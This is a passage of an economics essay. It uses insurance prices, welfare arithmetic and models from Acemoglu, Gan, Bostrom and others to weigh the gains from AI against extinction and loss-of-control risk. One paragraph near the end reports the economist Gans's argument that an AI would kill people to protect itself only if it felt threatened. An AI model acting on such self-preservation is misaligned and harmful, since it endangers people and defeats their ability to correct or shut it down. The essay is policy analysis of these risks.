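An insurance price is most useful as an upper bound on the insurer's estimate of the chance of a loss. If an insurer charges $1 million a year for $50 million of cover, it presumably expects to pay less than $1 million in claims, so it puts the yearly chance of a total loss below 2 percent. The bound fails if the insurer is underpricing to win customers. A high price is less informative, because it may reflect uncertainty and the cost of capital. Gallagher Re says that tests of AI models show what the models can do but not how often they fail or whether they fail together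 (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Insurers may charge more because of this uncertainty.

Catastrophe bonds have the same problem. Investors in a bond that pays 12 percent a year might expect to lose 4 percent and want twice that as a reward, or they might expect to lose 1.7 percent and want six times that. Differences between developers would be easier to interpret. If two bonds covered the same disaster and one developer had to pay twice as much, investors would probably consider that developer more dangerous.

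The price of an insurance policy contains no information about losses above the policy's limit. An insurer that covers the first $500 million of damage needs to know how often losses reach $500 million. Its expected claims hardly depend on whether one in ten or one in 10,000 of those disasters goes on to kill a tenth of humanity. The table shows the size of existing and proposed cover and how many deaths each would pay for at $14.2 million per death, though courts might award more or less.

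| Source of cover | Maximum payment | Deaths covered at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies | $50 million | 4 |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 21 |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, as proposed | $500 million | 35 |
| AI catastrophe bonds after growth, as proposed | $5 billion | 350 |
| Private cover as large as the nuclear industry's | $13.5 billion | 950 |

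A forecaster might try to extrapolate from smaller losses. Suppose that insurance prices, net of insurers' other charges, imply a 2 percent yearly chance of losing at least $100 million and a 1 percent chance of losing at least $200 million. If the probability keeps halving each time the loss doubles, the chance of losing at least $10 trillion is one in 5 million a year. If the price for $200 million implies 1.15 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimate becomes one in 500,000. Insurers can't measure a difference that small, but it changes the estimate tenfold. The forecaster must also assume that large disasters have the same causes as small ones.

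Forecasters can therefore use today's premiums to help forecast losses of up to a few hundred million dollars, and a large mutual or a nuclear-style pool might extend that range to around $13 billion. For larger losses, forecasters could use insurers' estimates of the damage from particular disasters but would have to find the probabilities elsewhere.

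## When leaving catastrophe out changes the policy advice

Insurance premiums and bond prices do not reveal the probability of extinction, but many decisions about AI do not require an estimate of it. When a policy does not affect humanity's chance of survival, an analyst can usually leave that chance out and still give good advice. But leaving it out when the policy does affect it can make bad advice look good.

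### Survival times value

Let S be the probability that humanity survives and V the value of the future if it does. With extinction valued at zero, expected welfare is

W = S × V + (1 − S) × 0 = S × V

Suppose a policy changes S to S′ and V to V′. It is worth adopting if S′ × V′ is greater than S × V, which means

V′/V > S/S′

If the policy doesn't affect S, the right side is 1 and only the change in V matters. An analyst who ignored S would then rank policies correctly whether the risk of extinction was 1 percent or 50 percent. If the policy lowers S, V has to rise to compensate, and for small changes the proportional gain in V must exceed the proportional loss in S. A policy that lowers the chance of survival from 99 to 97 percent has to raise V by 2.1 percent.

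V differs from GDP because its zero stands for death, so it includes everything that makes life worth living, and extra income adds little to it. If, as Jones estimates, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a lasting 1 percent rise in consumption raises V by about a sixth of 1 percent. Extinction risks of 1.6 and 24 percent would cancel the gains in mean GDP in the Anthropic institute's modest and extreme scenarios. Risks of roughly 0.3 and 4 percent would cancel the gains in V, even if consumption rises as much as GDP and stays higher.

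### Job retraining

Suppose a government spends $10,000 to retrain a worker who has lost a job to AI, and the worker then earns $1,000 a year more for 20 years. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the extra pay is worth about $14,900 today. Retraining almost certainly has no effect on the risk of extinction, but S still matters a little because the government pays now and extinction would cut the later benefits short.

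The LEAP experts' hazard of 0.08 percent a year lowers the value of the extra pay by about $110. Even Amodei's hazard of about 1 percent a year lowers it only to $13,600, well above the cost. Retraining stops being worthwhile only when the hazard approaches 5 percent a year, which would mean a more than 60 percent chance of extinction within the 20 years.

An ordinary forecast of what AI can do matters far more here. If AI takes the new job too after eight years, the extra pay is worth only about $7,000, and the government has wasted its money.

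### Half a point of growth

Suppose a government speeds up AI development, perhaps by relaxing safety rules, and economic growth is 0.5 percentage points higher for ten years. By the tenth year, output is about 5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. This example uses an American with 40 years left to live, whose life is valued at $10 million and whose share of GDP is $85,000 a year. It leaves out discounting and the growth that would have happened anyway.

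If output falls back to its old path after ten years, the gains add up to 27.5 percent of one year's output, or about $23,000. If output stays 5 percent higher for the remaining 30 years, the total is about $151,000. The table shows the added extinction risk that would cancel each gain.

| | Extra output ends after ten years | Extra output lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per person over 40 years | $23,000 | $151,000 |
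| Added risk that cancels it, if extinction would come at once | 0.23 points | 1.5 points |
| Added risk that cancels it, if extinction would come after ten years | 0.31 points | 2.0 points |
| Added risk that cancels it, if extinction would come at once and 400 years of human life count instead of 40 | 0.02 points | 1.7 points |

A forecast without catastrophe would favor the policy whether the extra output was temporary or lasting. If the policy added half a percentage point of extinction risk, it would do more harm than good if the extra output was temporary, but would still be worthwhile if it lasted. Counting future generations makes a large difference only in the temporary case, because a lasting gain would benefit those generations too.

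These limits are generous because they count all extra output as a benefit to people now. Counting only consumption would lower them by about a third. The limits also leave out everyone outside the United States. If only Americans received the extra output, but every life in the world counted for $10 million, even a lasting gain would justify only about 0.06 points of added risk.

The LEAP experts forecast a risk of catastrophe by 2050 that is 4 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If the speed of progress caused the whole difference and every such catastrophe meant extinction, even a lasting gain of this size would not outweigh the added risk. If each catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the expected share of people killed would rise by 0.4 percentage points, which a lasting gain could outweigh but a temporary one could not. One government's policy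 would also account for only part of the difference between slow and rapid progress.

The same calculation applies to the AI "Manhattan Project" in the 2026 growth survey. Economists expected the project to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Ten years of that extra growth would justify an added catastrophe risk of about 0.14 percentage points if the gain was temporary and 0.9 points if it lasted, before subtracting the project's cost.

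### Waiting to learn about harms

The growth example takes the added risk as given, but a government can also wait and learn how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Everyone survives the disaster, so it lowers V and leaves S unchanged. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

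A sector should switch when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss:

Extra output > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

The 2023 version of the paper has a worked example. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using it would be stuck, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The formula gives these dates for adopting the new one:

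| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a more capable technology should take longer to spread through the whole economy, because its potential damage grows with its abilities and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

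This result depends heavily on the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example. When damage grows by 3.8 percent a year, the growth nearly offsets the discounting, so the total discounted damage from being stuck forever is 500 times the first year's damage. When damage grows by 2.6 percent, the total is only 71 times the first year's. With a discount rate of 6 percent, every sector switches under the formula by year 24 for the faster technology and year 31 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears, but there is still a case for some delay.

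Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest taxing each sector according to the harm it might do or, if that is impractical, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

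Some models of AI adoption assume that society learns about harms at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans shows that the advice on how fast to adopt AI can change if people discover harms only by using it. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can later reverse course. This is a good argument about chatbots in schools or errors in medical software, but it is much weaker for extinction, because nobody could reverse it or learn from it.

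### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Slowing AI development can also give safety researchers more time. Gan examines a regulator who wants the monthly risk of catastrophe never to exceed a ceiling, and development never to fall more than a year behind schedule, so that a rival cannot overtake. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its example begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over those months is 75 percent, and three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months.

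Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed here, no rule can guarantee both that the danger stays under the ceiling and that the delay stays within 12 months.

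Gan proposes that the lab spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develop the AI on the original schedule, a year late. Its computing power quadruples during the wait, so it can do the same development work with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety research. The lab can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity. The lab's customers lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first 30 months.

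Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, but the S × V test can combine them. At the assumed productivity, the rule almost quadruples the chance of avoiding catastrophe, from 25 to 98 percent. For someone with 40 years left, losing 13 percent of five years is a loss of at most 1.6 percent, even if AI services provided everything that made those years worth living. The rule would therefore pass with a full-speed risk of 5 percent, though it might fail with a risk of 1 percent. This calculation leaves out people who might die waiting for a cure that AI would have found.

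Slowing AI development can make people less safe. If safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the computing power for AI development raises the risk by 5.4 points in Gan's scenario, because people live longer with each dangerous model before the period ends. Making labs use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points. Pausing after about month 16 with the usual amount of safety research also adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer.

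### Why companies race toward a loss

A company deciding whether to slow down will apply the test to its own interests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

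Dziuda explains why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the university's public policy school. A company that drops out will still suffer from a catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that safe AGI would bring the winner $100 billion, that a catastrophe would cost every company the equivalent of $300 billion, and that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The winner can expect to lose $20 billion, so no company would build AGI if it could prevent the others from doing so.

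If four rivals will build it regardless, a company that stays out faces an expected loss of $90 billion. Joining the race with a one-in-five chance of winning reduces that loss to $76 billion. The company would be better off joining even if doing so raised the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 34 percent. Yet all five companies would prefer that none of them raced.

This helps explain why AI executives warn about the danger and call for regulation while continuing to invest billions. A rule that binds every company can increase S, but a company that slows down alone may achieve little unless its rivals slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should do so if the company's commitment to slow down is credible.

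However, limiting companies' computing power can make AGI less safe. In the model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, more resources can also make AGI safer because each company can do more safety work. The researchers see merit in reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, or in a cautious public project that encourages private companies to be more careful.

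### When faster growth makes people safer

Leaving S out can also make a policy look worse than it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a world that is already dangerous. If the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, the total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

Cumulative hazard = sum over all levels A of δ(A) × time spent at A

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year until technology makes it safe, which would take 50 years at the current pace of progress. The chance of extinction over that period is 9.5 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 4.9 percent. If all progress stopped before humanity was safe, extinction would eventually be certain. Faster progress would increase both S and V, so a forecast that counted only the extra output would understate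 the benefits.

This argument works only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to, because richer people will pay more for safety. The danger would rise and then fall, as pollution does in some economic models. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

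The argument fits AI less well than technology as a whole, because the result applies when every technology speeds up together, including vaccines, safety tools and good institutions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can fail if some protections don't speed up with the rest. In their example, independent safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up the dangerous technology alone lowers the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero.

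The effect of a faster pace also depends on the source of the danger. If each new model carries a separate risk of catastrophe, doubling the pace brings those risks forward without changing their total. If labs also have less time to test each model, the total risk rises.

### The deaths that delay costs

Bostrom's case for speed depends on a large increase in V for people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years. Measured in years of life, V rises 35-fold, so the gamble remains worthwhile until S falls to one thirty-fifth, which is a 97 percent risk of extinction. If AI added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

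Discounting lowers the limit sharply because most of the extra years lie in the distant future. If they count for 3 percent less with each year of waiting, a 97 percent limit becomes 44 percent. Expected years of life may also be a poor guide to such a choice. Few people would agree to kill 97 percent of the population so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, but by this measure that is equivalent to taking a 97 percent chance that everyone dies.

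Bostrom's argument about delay is stronger. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. Waiting is worthwhile only while the reduction in risk from safety work outweighs these deaths. In Bostrom's model, if the current risk from AI is 20 percent, another year's delay has to lower it by at least 1.9 percentage points. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is shortest when safety research either finishes quickly or moves so slowly that waiting achieves little.

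The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, a year's delay would need to lower a 20 percent risk by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

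Bostrom often favors developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most by studying the finished system. In several of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop AGI sooner than would happen by default. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

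In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom says that anyone who wants the best timeline overall must consider other important factors. For someone who values a long human future, the deaths during a short delay are a small loss compared with even a slight increase in extinction risk. Someone who cares only about living people can reasonably be more impatient, particularly if they are old or ill.

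### Objections to using uncertain probabilities

Leaving catastrophe out of a forecast amounts to guessing that the policy adds no risk, so it doesn't avoid the simplest objection to including catastrophe, which is that its probability is invented. The guess is safe for job retraining but needs a defense for AI development.

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious discussion about AI. He also worries that such numbers distract people from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. AI forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050, well above his figure for AI alone. Even an accurate number may not be enough. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't foresee that people would get it from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that the risk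 from AI was exactly 5 percent would still not know whether to fear misuse, an accident or a loss of control, and each calls for different safeguards. Harford's point is a good reason to describe how a catastrophe might happen, but it doesn't show that a policy's effect on S is zero.

The economist Gans argues that an AI would kill people to protect itself only if it felt threatened, and that people have little reason to threaten something so valuable. He says we are not slowing AI down because its economic value is too high. His argument gives some reason to assign a lower probability to this kind of catastrophe. But an AI could also cause a disaster without feeling threatened, and some people could try to shut down a technology that most people value. Gans thinks that people misusing AI is a more immediate danger.

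He also reports that the economist Judith Chevalier inferred that a life is valued at about $750,000 from what society spends to deal with asteroid impacts. At that value, half a percentage point of growth for ten years would justify an added extinction risk of 3 percentage points if the gain was temporary and 17 if it lasted. But $750,000 spread over 40 years is less than $19,000 a year, about a third of what an average American consumes. The figure probably reflects governments' lack of attention to asteroids more than the value people place on their lives.

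A more philosophical worry is that if extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it will dominate every decision. That doesn't happen if analysts count only living people and use the usual dollar value for each life. Avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction is then worth one cent per American, or about $3.3 million for the whole country. Tiny risks can dominate if analysts also count trillions of future people, because almost any policy might change the odds of extinction by one in a billion. But nobody could tell whether such a policy would raise or lower the odds, so analysts have good reason to ignore effects that small unless they can explain how the policy would cause them.

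### Deciding without an exact probability

An analyst can often give useful advice with only a range of estimates for the risk a policy adds. If a policy would raise annual growth by half a percentage point for ten years and the gain would last, it is worth adopting only if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk. It passes that test if plausible estimates of the added risk run from 0.01 to 0.1 points, and fails if they run from 3 to 10. A range of zero to 5 points doesn't settle the question, and an analyst who reported only the growth would hide that uncertainty.

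Even then, the decision may not require much precision. Suppose the added risk is either zero or 5 points. The policy is worthwhile only if the higher figure has less than about a 30 percent chance of being right. People who disagree about whether that chance is 50 or 80 percent can still agree to reject the policy. As with the break-even analysis of regulations, they only need to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

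Another approach is to choose rules that work under many different assumptions. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that does not know what an AI company knows or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology itself, using the information it has, and makes that the maximum speed. It revises the limit as it learns more. The company can go more slowly if it discovers a danger.

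They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much more it stands to gain than the public. Expansion is irreversible in their model, so a company that holds back keeps open the option of stopping. The regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and will set the wrong limit if that probability is wrong.

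Gan's regulator instead needs to know the lowest plausible productivity of safety research, which may be easier to investigate than the probability of extinction. If researchers could show that productivity was at least as high as the scenario assumes, rather than at least 69 percent as high, the regulator could keep both promises by giving up 4.1 percent of five years of AI services instead of 13 percent.
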